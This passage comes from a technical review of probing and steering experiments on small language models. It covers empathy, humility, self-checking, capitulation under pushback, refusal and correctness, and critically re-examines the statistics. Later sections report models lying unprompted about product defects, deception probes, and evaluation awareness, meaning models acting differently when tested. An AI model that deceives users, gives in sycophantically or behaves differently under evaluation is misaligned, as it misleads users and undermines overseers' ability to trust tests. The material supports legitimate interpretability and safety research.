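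The other two probes failed on these 12 responses. Qwen's classified five correctly and Dolphin's seven. Cadile attributes this to each model having its own coordinates, so that a direction from one means nothing in another. Models do differ in this way, but that can't explain the result, because each probe must have been applied to its own model's hidden states. The three models' hidden states have 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 numbers, so a probe fitted to one can't be applied to another. A simpler explanation is that the two probes, despite near-perfect scores on written pairs, did not generalise to a different kind of text. With 12 responses, a moderate correlation is still possible for either probe.

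### Steering towards and away from empathy

For steering, Cadile scaled the direction to length 1 and added it with multipliers from -20 to 20 (-10 to 10 for Dolphin). Cadile used ten non-zero multipliers for Phi-3 and eight for Qwen. Every success rate reported for a single layer and scenario is a multiple of 10% for Phi-3 and of 12.5% for Qwen, so a success rate seems to be the share of multipliers that moved the responses the intended way. If so, a useless direction could score about 50% by chance, and the averages for Phi-3 and Qwen are not far above that.

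Qwen did better at layer 16, where seven of the eight multipliers succeeded in two of the three scenarios. In the harassment scenario, a multiplier of −10 made Qwen continue the mission, while +10 made it step in to help the victim. In a scenario about a suicidal user, however, Phi-3 and Qwen both scored 50% at every layer in the results table. Cadile interprets this as resistance to manipulation in a safety-critical situation. But the vector may have had no effect, or the responses may already have been so empathic that only the negative multipliers could change them.

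Dolphin became more empathic in nearly every test, but subtracting the vector produced empty responses, fragments of code and endless repetitions of "move". Cadile suggests that safety training may make a model more robust to steering, but steering strength is a confounding factor. At layer 12 of Dolphin, the two groups of texts differ by 0.99 along the direction, so a multiplier of 10 moves the state about ten times that distance. At layer 16 of Qwen, they differ by 12.34, so even a multiplier of 20 moves the state only 1.6 times that distance. Relative to these differences, Dolphin was steered about six times as strongly as Qwen. Steering strength can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3 remained at least 90% coherent when its state at layer 8 was moved nearly eight times the difference between the groups.

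*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that the Big Five personality traits could be detected well but not steered reliably in a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Forty-five cognitive actions in Gemma

Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions" in Gemma-3-4B. Several of these, such as self-questioning, reconsidering a belief and suspending judgment, are close to the dispositions discussed here. Gemma wrote the training texts itself, 700 for each action and 31,500 in all. Each prompt contained the action's name and description, one of 20 everyday settings, and an instruction to write a first-person example of two to four sentences. A text for suspending judgment might read: "My neighbour says the new café is dreadful. I haven't been yet, so I'll wait and see."

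Chulo and Joshi added the words "The cognitive action being demonstrated here is" to each text before recording the hidden state. They wanted a consistent final token, but the addition also changes what the probes measure. Gemma has to name the action to continue that sentence, so a hidden state that predicts the next word well encodes the name. The probes may therefore detect how Gemma classifies the action in a story, which is very different from whether Gemma suspends judgment when it answers a user. The texts can also name the action, because the prompt for writing them didn't forbid it.

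The accuracy figures are inconsistent. The main text gives an average AUROC of 0.78 over the 45 actions. An appendix gives 0.948 for the best layer. It also gives each action's average over all layers, which ranges from 0.778 for responding to emotions to 0.988 for suspending judgment. If the lowest score is 0.778, the average over actions should be higher than 0.78. The ranking of actions is still informative. Each probe separates one action from the other 44, and the list contains 15 emotional actions, many of which overlap. "Responding to emotions" and "managing emotions" are hard to tell apart in a three-sentence story, so a low score may reflect the list of categories more than the model.

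Chulo and Joshi then used the probes to explain a steering result. They computed a steering vector from correct and incorrect answers to questions about what a character believes. In one story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and while she is busy elsewhere, a colleague swaps it for almond milk. The correct answer is that the barista still believes the pitcher holds oat milk. On 1,000 questions of this kind, steering raised Gemma's accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%.

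Each question had two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Gemma started well below chance, presumably because it tended to report what was really in the pitcher, and steering brought it nearly up to chance. A vector that merely confused the model would also have raised its accuracy towards 50%. The 217 answers that went from wrong to right, and the 75 that must have gone from right to wrong, fit either explanation.

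To find out what had changed inside the model, they counted the layers from 10 to 20 where each probe detected its action, with and without steering. With steering, the probe for perceiving emotions detected its action at about two more layers on average, and the one for questioning at about one fewer. They concluded that emotional processing "mediates" the improvement.

The counts can't support that conclusion. With steering along a vector $v$, the score of a probe with weights $w$ becomes

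$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha \, (w \cdot v)$$

The second term depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. If the steering vector overlaps with the emotion probe, the probe's score rises on every text, including text unrelated to emotion. Chulo and Joshi computed steering vectors for layers 14 to 30, which include seven of the eleven layers they counted. To show mediation, they would have to block the change along the emotion direction and see whether the improvement disappears.

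### Self-correction and a one-word cue

In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) studied self-correction in Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B. They gave each model a maths problem with a deliberately flawed solution, followed by a single word or symbol. After "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check", Qwen reached the right answer about 40% of the time and Gemma about 60%. After "Answer", "Result" or "Output", the rates were 5% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. After neutral symbols such as "#" or "%", they were about 30% and 34%.

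The reflection direction is the mean difference between the hidden states at these words. The contrast therefore includes the identity of the word, which reveals the label more directly than any other cue in these experiments. It also includes the difference between continuing a calculation and stating a result, which may be most of what the cue words change.

Chang and colleagues found evidence of something beyond spelling. They searched the models' vocabularies for other words that shift the hidden state in the same direction. In Gemma, they found "Oops", which led to the right answer 70% of the time, more often than any of the original cues. In Qwen, a search for words with similar input embeddings (the vectors fed into the first layer) gave less useful results, including "Await" and "Unchecked". Adding the direction at the cue word also improved accuracy, though less than writing "Wait"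 did. Subtracting it had a larger effect.

In these small models, several words seem to share a representation of something like "go over this again". But the experimenters supplied both the mistakes and the cue. A model with a disposition to check its work would do so without a cue such as "Wait".

A contrast between longer instructions has the same weakness. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) compares prompts that ask Qwen3-4B-Thinking for detailed or concise reasoning, and finds that their hidden states separate almost linearly across the layers. Any model that can follow these instructions has to represent which one it received.

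### Confidence and caution

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, looked for six states, two of which are close to humility and caution. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts for each state, with the same question in both prompts of a pair. For self-assessed capability, one prompt described the model as an experienced mathematician and the other as "a small model that often makes mistakes". For perceived risk, one prompt described the problem as safety-critical and the other as just practice. The probe's input was the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

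In Qwen3-0.6B, the only small model in the study, probes at the best layer were 68% accurate for capability and 66% for risk. The average over all six states was 63%, compared with 85% for a 14-billion-parameter model and nearly 100% for one with 30 billion. Picking the best of 28 layers on 80 test examples could give an uninformative probe about 60% accuracy if the layers were independent. They aren't, so the selection effect is smaller, but the result for the small model is still weak. Steering clearly changed only one of the six states in the small model, the amount of effort put into the answer.

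In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for effort was 100% accurate after the first layer. One of its two prompts asked for an immediate answer and the other asked for all the reasoning. After one layer, the model has had little opportunity to process more than the wording, so the perfect score may reflect only the difference in wording between the prompts.

Li and colleagues argue against this explanation by testing the probes on questions from another benchmark, where accuracy averaged 81% across the Qwen models. However, they put the same framing templates in front of the new questions, so a probe that detected the phrase "safety-critical" would still pass. New wordings for the same states would have been a more informative test, as would prompts from which a model had to infer that a mistake could be dangerous.

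### Stricter contrast sets

Some experimenters have tried to remove obvious clues to the trait from their prompts. For *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B wrote stories in which characters feel one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. Each model then read both sets of stories, so that the experimenters could separate the effect of the model reading from that of the model writing. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studies financial risk in Gemma 3 4B, contrasting paper gains and losses with those already settled. It fits a direction on 756 matched pairs and tests it on 40 more that a different language model wrote.

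*U-Space* (2026) keeps words for uncertainty out of its prompts and then decodes the resulting directions into words. Although the prompts are in English, the decoded words include terms related to uncertainty in other languages. This is good evidence that a direction can capture a meaning the prompts never state, rather than simply detecting words. But the model may still be representing the uncertainty of the situation in the prompt rather than doubt about its own answer.

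Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, had Qwen2.5-7B act out each trait rather than read about it. They gave it scenarios that different kinds of people would handle differently, ten for each of 385 trait scales. A second language model rejected scenarios that mentioned the trait, then discarded responses that showed it too weakly. Human annotators who didn't know the intended trait agreed with that model's ratings on 73% of a sample, about as often as they agreed with one another.

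This deals with trait words in the scenarios and with responses that miss their target, but the instruction still contains the trait word. The system prompt told Qwen to be a fictional character "known for being" cunning, for example, and attention can carry that word into the hidden states of the response. Leaving out the characters did not help, since the prompt was then just the trait term, and it also led the model to suppress negative traits. A model that normally avoids cunning can evidently play a cunning character when asked, so the direction for cunning describes a role the model can take on.

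The result may also depend on whether the model reads or writes the texts. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared the two for 20 emotions. In SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), the average cosine between emotion vectors was 0.36 when the model wrote stories and 0.67 when it read prepared passages, so writing gave more distinct directions. Writing also did better in the other six comparisons, which included models of up to 8 billion parameters. But Jeong used ten stories and only three passages per emotion, and took the hidden state from the middle of the stories but the end of the passages. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

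### Recognising a trait and having it

A high AUROC on a contrast set shows that a model's hidden states distinguish texts or performances that show the trait from those that don't. It is weak evidence of how the model itself behaves. In Cadile's results, Qwen without steering responded more empathically than Phi-3 or Dolphin in most scenarios. But the three models' best AUROCs were 1.000, 1.000 and 0.996, so an engineer could not have used them to decide which model to trust with a distressed user.

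A model may use the same direction to recognise a trait in a text and to govern its own behaviour. The steering results for Qwen and the correlation for Phi-3 give this idea some support. But a contrast set can't test it, because the experimenter decides which prompt in each pair shows the trait, and the model's own tendency doesn't vary.

One way to avoid relying on such prompts is to study cases where the model shows the trait on its own. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that often writes "wait" and then reconsiders. They compared the hidden state just before that word with states at similar tokens, such as full stops, after which the model did not reconsider within the next 100 tokens. The two groups separated clearly on a two-dimensional map of the hidden states. The word "wait" can't explain the separation,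 since the model had not yet written it, and no instruction told the model when to reflect. The preceding text still might, because a model is more likely to check a calculation it has just finished than one it is still doing.

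## Studies that label what the model did

Zhu and colleagues waited for the model to reflect without being told to. Other researchers apply this approach to whole responses. They give a model ordinary prompts, have a judge label the behaviour in each response, train a probe to predict those labels, and test the probe on responses to new prompts.

In this design no prompt asks for the trait, so a probe can't succeed by detecting an instruction. But the experimenter loses control over the examples. If the model rarely shows the trait, the probe has few positive examples to learn from. The judge will also mislabel some responses. Behaviour depends on the question too, so a probe for mistakes may only be detecting hard questions.

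### Sadasivan's cooking probes

Sadasivan first labeled responses by whether they were correct, because a humble model needs some internal sign that its answer may be wrong. Gemma 4 E2B was about as assertive when it was wrong as when it was right, but it might have had such a sign that didn't affect its wording. If so, an engineer could have used a probe to decide where to insert a hedge. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger language model, wrote a checklist of three to five facts for each cooking question, and a response counted as correct if it contained at least half of them.

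Sadasivan split the 100 labelled responses into five parts and used each part to test a probe trained on the other four, a procedure called cross-validation. The AUROC was 0.683, but it fell to 0.516 on responses to the 193 fresh prompts.

The next tests checked whether the choice of layer, model or trait explained the low AUROC on fresh data. Averaging the last four layers raised it only to 0.557, and SmolLM2-1.7B scored 0.519. For the dispositions, DeepSeek rated each of Gemma's responses from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as positive. Deliberateness meant explaining a technique as a teacher would, and persistence meant giving a complete answer. DeepSeek also rated factual accuracy as a second measure of correctness.

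| Trait | Positives among the first 100 | Cross-validated AUROC | Positives among the fresh 193 | Fresh AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 79 | 0.599 | 123 | 0.515 |
| Deliberateness | 81 | 0.481 | 147 | 0.439 |
| Self-verification | 26 | 0.594 | 76 | 0.518 |
| Persistence | 47 | 0.510 | 130 | 0.442 |
| Factual accuracy | 49 | 0.533 | 101 | 0.480 |

Sadasivan recommends the whole sequence as a five-step check for claims of this kind: cross-validate, test on fresh prompts from an independent source, test every disposition in question, average several layers, and repeat the main test on a model from another family. A good cross-validated score does not count as evidence by itself, and a probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.63 on the fresh prompts. The check takes little effort, and here the second step alone overturned the first result. But it only guards against false positives,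 and does not show whether the procedure could detect a subtle trait that was present.

Sadasivan had also tried to train dispositions into small models, but the training made them worse at their tasks. The share of a set of programming problems that Qwen3-0.6B solved fell from 36% to 28%, and Gemma's coverage of the cooking checklists fell from 45% to 38%. Attempts to shift dispositions by weakening selected attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, did not clearly succeed either.

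### What the cooking results rule out

Gemma gave 55 correct responses out of 193, so the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about 0.05. The probe's AUROC of 0.516 on Gemma is compatible with a true value from about 0.43 to 0.61, which rules out a good detector. The SmolLM2 result rules out very little, because that model answered only nine of the fresh questions correctly. The standard error there is about 0.10, and the range extends to 0.71.

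The disposition probes did not work in cross-validation either, so their scores on the fresh prompts don't show a collapse. None of their cross-validated scores is two standard errors above 0.5. The fresh scores below 0.5 can be explained by chance, since all of them are within 1.5 standard errors of 0.5 and about half of all useless probes score below it. Sadasivan instead takes them as a sign that the probes had picked up topic or length.

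Gemma's rate of correct answers by the checklists also differed between the two sets of prompts, falling from 58% to 28.5%, while its accuracy by DeepSeek's ratings hardly changed, going from 49% to 52%. The new checklists may have been stricter. Of the 193 fresh responses, 55 were correct by the checklists and 101 were accurate by the ratings, so the two measures disagreed on at least 46, and no probe can do well against both.

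The humility labels look worse. Of the first 100 responses, 38 were wrong but assertive, so at most 62 could count as suitably hedged. DeepSeek gave 79 responses a good mark for hedging. If it rated the same 100 responses, as seems to be the case, at least 17 confident mistakes entered the training data as examples of humility.

Small samples also make a real direction hard to find. Suppose that the two classes are $\delta$ standard deviations apart along one direction, and that hidden states vary equally in all $D$ directions. An experimenter estimates the mean difference from $n$ examples, half from each class. Random errors add about $4D/n$ to the squared length of the estimate, so on new examples the separation is only about

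$$d' \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4D/n}}$$

With $\delta = 1$, the true direction has an AUROC of 0.76, but if $D = 1{,}536$ and $n = 100$, the estimated direction would score about 0.54 on fresh prompts. With $\delta = 2$, the true direction has an AUROC of 0.92 and the estimated one would score about 0.64. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes $D$ effectively smaller. With $D = 100$, the estimated direction would score 0.62 for $\delta = 1$ and 0.84 for $\delta = 2$. Sadasivan used logistic regression rather than the mean difference, but that method has the same problem. So Gemma's 0.516 is fairly good evidence against a strong correctness direction at the final token, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

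Sadasivan averaged the activity of each attention head in Qwen3.5-0.8B over correct and over wrong responses. In the top heads, the two groups were more than 1.3 standard deviations apart along the mean difference, yet their averages were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.96 to 0.998. Sadasivan concluded that no linear boundary separates the groups, but nearly parallel averages don't rule one out. For example, the averages (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but the second coordinate separates the classes almost perfectly if its standard deviation within each class is 0.5. A better reason to distrust the 1.3 is that it seems to come from the same responses that defined the direction. On its own training examples, a mean difference separates even meaningless labels by about $\sqrt{4D/n}$ standard deviations, which is 1.3 for 100 examples and only 42 directions.

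Sadasivan thinks the failures happened because the hidden state at the final token mostly encodes the end of a long, confident answer about cooking, which right and wrong answers share. That is plausible, but every probe in the experiment used the final token, including the one that averaged four layers, so the results can't show whether another token would have worked better.

### Giving in to pushback

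In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) instead used the hidden state before the response. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer with four scripts: plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and a claim that everyone else disagreed. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of episodes and Llama in 43.1%. When the first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one in 12.5% and 14.0% of episodes, respectively.

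A language model classified each response by its final answer. Searching the response for the correct answer missed many capitulations, since "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct answer, "Mars". The search underestimated the capitulation rate by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

The probe used the last token of the pushback. Some questions invite capitulation more than others, so a plain mean difference could have picked up the topic. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore compared episodes within each question. For each of the $Q$ questions on which the model gave in to at least one script and held firm against another, they subtracted one average hidden state from the other, and then averaged the results:

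$$v = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\bar{h}_{q,\,\text{gave in}} - \bar{h}_{q,\,\text{held firm}}\right)$$

They tested the direction on questions they hadn't used to calculate it. To estimate chance performance, they repeated the procedure 20 times, each time shuffling the labels within each question. They counted the direction as usable only if its AUROC reached 0.70, a threshold they set in advance, and exceeded the shuffled average by two standard deviations.

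A pilot with 52 episodes from Qwen shows why these precautions were necessary. The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.814 on its own training examples, and it scored between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. Cover's theorem would suggest that high training scores are to be expected with 1,536 coordinates and so few episodes. The score on held-out questions was 0.53. The score on the training examples also fell to 0.62 as the sample grew to 355 episodes.

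With the full data, the best layer scored 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, so both failed. Qwen's score was slightly above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574. But 0.582 is the highest score from 28 layers, and the shuffled-label average of 0.504 suggests that the threshold was calculated for a single layer.

Even this small signal may come from the wording of the pushback, since the four episodes for a question differ only in the script the user follows. Qwen gave in to plain doubt 49.7% of the time and to the emotional appeal 37.7% of the time. Llama showed the reverse pattern, giving in to plain doubt 37.8% of the time and to the emotional appeal 52.4% of the time. Based on the counts over all episodes, a classifier given only the script could reach an AUROC of about 0.56 for Qwen and 0.57 for Llama. A classifier using the hidden states did hardly any better. The reversal raises some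 doubt about whether "standing firm" is a single disposition in these models, since how firm a model appears depends on who is pushing back and how.

Aamir and Bin Adil included a positive control to show that their method could detect a direction known to exist. The same procedure separated prompts with pushback from prompts without it, with an AUROC of 1.000 in both models. This rules out a gross error, such as mixed-up labels. It is weak evidence that the method can detect subtle traits, because a prompt with pushback is longer and has an extra turn. The method found the difference by layer 1 or 2, before the model had done much processing.

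The earlier formula gives a rough idea of the procedure's sensitivity. Suppose each of Qwen's 48 usable questions provided two episodes of each kind. In the worst case, with equal variation in all 1,536 directions, the true direction would need an AUROC of about 0.93 for the estimated direction to reach 0.70. If the variation were confined to 100 directions, the true direction would need about 0.80. A more convincing control would add a small vector to the hidden states of randomly chosen episodes and measure how large the vector must be for the procedure to detect it.

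Both models always chose the most likely next token, so the hidden states computed from the prompt fully determined whether the model would give in. This suggests that the information exists somewhere in the model. The null result means that nobody could find it as a single direction at the last token with data from about 50 questions. It may be spread over several tokens, encoded non-linearly, or located in the attention heads (see the section on steering experiments). Still, neither model offers a usable capitulation probe for an engineer with a similar amount of data.

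### Refusing instead of making something up

Probes at the same position have done much better at predicting refusals. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked four small models factual questions and sorted the responses into correct answers, refusals and confabulations, which are confident wrong answers. The main benchmark has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. They cover famous facts, obscure facts and events that happened after the models' training data ended.

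Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and confabulated on 402. A probe at the last token of the question separated the coming refusals from the coming confabulations with an AUROC of 0.944. Kazei had compressed each hidden state to its 16 main directions of variation, which leaves a probe with 549 examples little room to overfit. (In the formula above, $4D/n$ falls from 61 to about 0.12.)

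Kazei also tested how much of this could be predicted from the question alone, using several simple classifiers that received only features such as its words, length, subject area and any year it mentioned. The probe beat the best of them by 7.4 percentage points of accuracy in Qwen and by 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was only 2.2 points, but that comparison had only 12 confabulations, because Llama refused 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. On two other sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's refusal probe beat the text classifiers by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

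These are predictions of behaviour, made just before the model writes its first word. When Kazei converted Qwen's probe direction into scores for the next token, the top ten tokens were all versions of "as", and nearly all of Qwen's refusals start with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe works best at the last layer, where the model is about to output that word. This might also explain why refusal is much easier to predict than capitulation. If a model apologises first both when it gives in and when it holds firm, you can't tell from its first word which it will do.

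Beginning with a refusal phrase does not guarantee that the model will refuse. When Kazei forced Qwen to begin with a typical refusal opening on questions it had got wrong, only about a third of the responses ended up as refusals. In the others, the model went on to give an answer.

Refusal in Qwen doesn't amount to humility either. All 147 refusals were responses to questions about recent events. On the older questions, Qwen gave 156 wrong answers and never refused. It has apparently learned to decline when a question mentions a recent date. That is useful, but a humble model would also decline older questions it can't answer correctly, such as who won an award in 1968.

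### Signs of a correct answer

A humble or self-checking model would have to track whether its answers are correct, though correctness is not itself a disposition. Kazei trained probes to predict correctness from the same position. The table gives the probes' accuracy minus that of the best classifier that saw only the question, in percentage points, on samples with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

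| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Llama's result is the best evidence so far that a small model can have a linear signal of its own likely errors. It doesn't depend on refusals, because 20.8 of the 24.9 points remained when Kazei left them out. Kazei also ran a harder test than Sadasivan's, training correctness probes on one of the three question sets and testing them on the other two without refitting. Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, while those for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost all of it. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports similar transfer between sets of factual questions in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so Llama 3.2 3B may behave like a larger model in this respect.

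Size alone can't explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B is bigger than Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei suggests that training is responsible. Meta's developers found questions that Llama 3 answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse them, while the published reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. That would be encouraging, because it would mean developers can create such a direction. But the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet trained the same model with and without this step.

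A stronger text classifier might reduce the margins. In *HARISSA (2026)*, a classifier given only the question predicted whether the model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its AUROC was only 0.53, presumably because the difficulty of a medical question depends on which facts the model has learned. HARISSA's probes worked better after the answer than before it.

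*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematical reasoning in models that write long chains of reasoning and often reach several provisional answers on the way. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters. A language model marked each provisional answer as right or wrong, and the probe predicted this label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of that stretch of reasoning. The MATH benchmark yielded 7,388 training examples from 988 problems. Many of the probes were linear, but some had an extra non-linear layer.

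Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.7 on new problems, although one of their results for an 8-billion-parameter model is 0.67. They also give the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. On MATH, about 68% of the small model's provisional answers were right, so predicting 68% every time would score 0.22. The probe did clearly better, scoring 0.12. On a set of logic puzzles, only about 21% were right, and predicting 21% every time would score 0.16. The probe scored 0.20, so its probabilities were less accurate than that constant prediction, though it may still have ranked the answers usefully.

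Sadasivan's probe failed at what looks like the same position, the last token in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues had about 70 times as many examples, and a judge could mark their answers with little doubt. Their hidden states also came from the middle of the reasoning, where the model could still keep the answer or try again, whereas Sadasivan's came from the end of a cooking answer, where no such choice remained.

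Part of this success could come from recognising easy problems, which models usually answer correctly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models (2026)* examines this possibility in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. But they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

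A model with such a signal doesn't necessarily check its work sensibly. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe gave an answer a high enough probability of being correct. This shortened the reasoning by about 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without early stopping, the model kept rechecking answers that the probe could already identify from its hidden states as probably right. For the model to have a disposition to self-check, the signal would need to affect whether it continues reasoning. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found part of such a link in a model trained on a number puzzle. Disabling as few as three attention heads could stop that model from verifying its answers.

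### Deception without an instruction

Results for deception in small models vary widely, and the definition of a lie seems to account for much of the variation. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5 models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and discarded arguments that didn't follow the instruction. At 1.5 billion parameters, probes could not tell the two kinds of argument apart, and below 3 billion their accuracy stayed under 70%. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, even when the probe was trained on lies about geography and tested on lies about science or history. But the AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the lies. In both experiments, the label depends largely on what the experimenter asked the model to do.

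Glover's *Caught and Corrected* gave models 48 scenarios in which the truth was inconvenient. In one, a customer asks a sales assistant about a battery that the assistant knows loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. The models often lied without being told to. Another language model compared each response with the facts of the scenario and graded it as honest or deceptive. The direction was the difference in mean activations between honest and deceptive responses, taken over the response tokens.

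In Gemma-3-4B, the only small model of the four, the AUROC was 0.84. Glover compared deceptive responses only with honest responses to the same scenario, and tested each scenario with a direction computed from the others. The probe therefore could not succeed by learning which scenarios elicit lies, or by memorising words specific to one scenario, such as words about batteries. The AUROC was 0.86 after Glover removed the effect of response length, so length does not explain the result.

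The probe could still be detecting evasive writing. It is applied to the finished response, and a salesman's reply that avoids mentioning the defect may sound much like an agent's reply that avoids mentioning its own error rate. Glover's other measurements fit this explanation. The direction is almost identical to one built only from ratings of concealment, with a cosine of at least 0.98, and the probe tends to miss outright falsehoods that conceal little. A text classifier trained on the same responses, with whole scenarios held out in the same way, would show how much the hidden states add beyond the text. However, in a steering experiment, adding the direction to Gemma's hidden states made its answers more honest, which suggests that the direction captures more than writing style.

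Glover's probes scored close to chance at the last token of the prompt. Responses to the same scenario follow much the same prompt, so the hidden states at that token can hardly differ, which leaves a probe almost nothing to distinguish them by. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the model decides to deceive only once it starts writing. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, avoided this problem by comparing across scenarios in a 70-billion-parameter model, and still found an AUROC of only 0.604 at the last prompt token, against 0.981 on the response. A probe may therefore detect uninstructed deception well once the model has written it, but predict it poorly beforehand.

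## Control experiments on what the probe has picked up

Glover's probe may have been detecting evasive writing instead of deception, and nearly every high score described so far is open to a similar objection. The wording of the examples may have revealed their labels, or the probe may have memorised the examples. Control experiments test such explanations by changing one part of the procedure and measuring the score again.

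### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known control comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict that tag. "Run" might get tag 17 whether it appears as a noun or a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. They call this a control task and define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

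A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network could learn almost any tags, its high accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes the word itself easier to recognise.

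Suppose a researcher has four responses to each of 50 questions, trains a humility probe on some of the responses, and gets an AUROC of 0.80 on the rest. As a control task, the researcher gives each question a random label, shared by all four responses, and repeats the procedure. If the control scores 0.75, the selectivity is only 0.05 and most of the original score could come from recognising the questions, whereas a control score of 0.52 would mean that memorised questions explain very little of it.

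Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a method that probes a model through its prompt. The method scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones, so it appeared to be the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that hidden states can still contain information about the random tags, because each tag depends on the word and hidden states encode words.

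A control can also test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when the experimenters transplant them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the experimenters gave all states at a position the same random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 in AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they were detecting more than position. Aamir and Bin Adil's shuffling within each question follows the same logic.

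Random labels are less informative when the mean difference is computed on one set of texts and tested on another. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words it met in training, so memorisation can't help in that test. Shuffling the labels of the contrast set still gives a useful baseline, but a direction can beat it through wording alone. Suppose the humble texts average 1 higher than the others on a humility coordinate and 3 higher on a formality coordinate. The mean difference is (1, 3), while shuffled labels give something close to (0, 0). If the model had no humility coordinate, the mean difference would be (0, 3), and it might beat the shuffled labels by almost as much. To test whether the concept contributes anything, the experimenter has to keep the concept and change the wording.

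### One concept in 36 framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. A model that behaves differently under test would make the test misleading. Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness by taking the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, with byte-identical tasks throughout. In one evaluation framing, human supervisors are watching a trial. The ordinary-use framings include an agent midway through a job, an application's back end, and a private chat.

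The experiment covered ten models from four families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. All but one have about 3 billion or fewer. Directions built from the same pair of framings, but on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had an average of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The first number is less impressive than it looks because Noël averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt. Attention only passes information forward, so the tokens of a framing placed before the task have the same hidden states whatever the task is. Even a single task recovered the direction with a cosine of 0.99. In Manek's published contrast set, whose items vary in form, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction, though separate halves of the set agreed at 0.93. Averaging over the framing's tokens doesn't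 explain the low agreement between framings, which was 0.35 at the last token alone.

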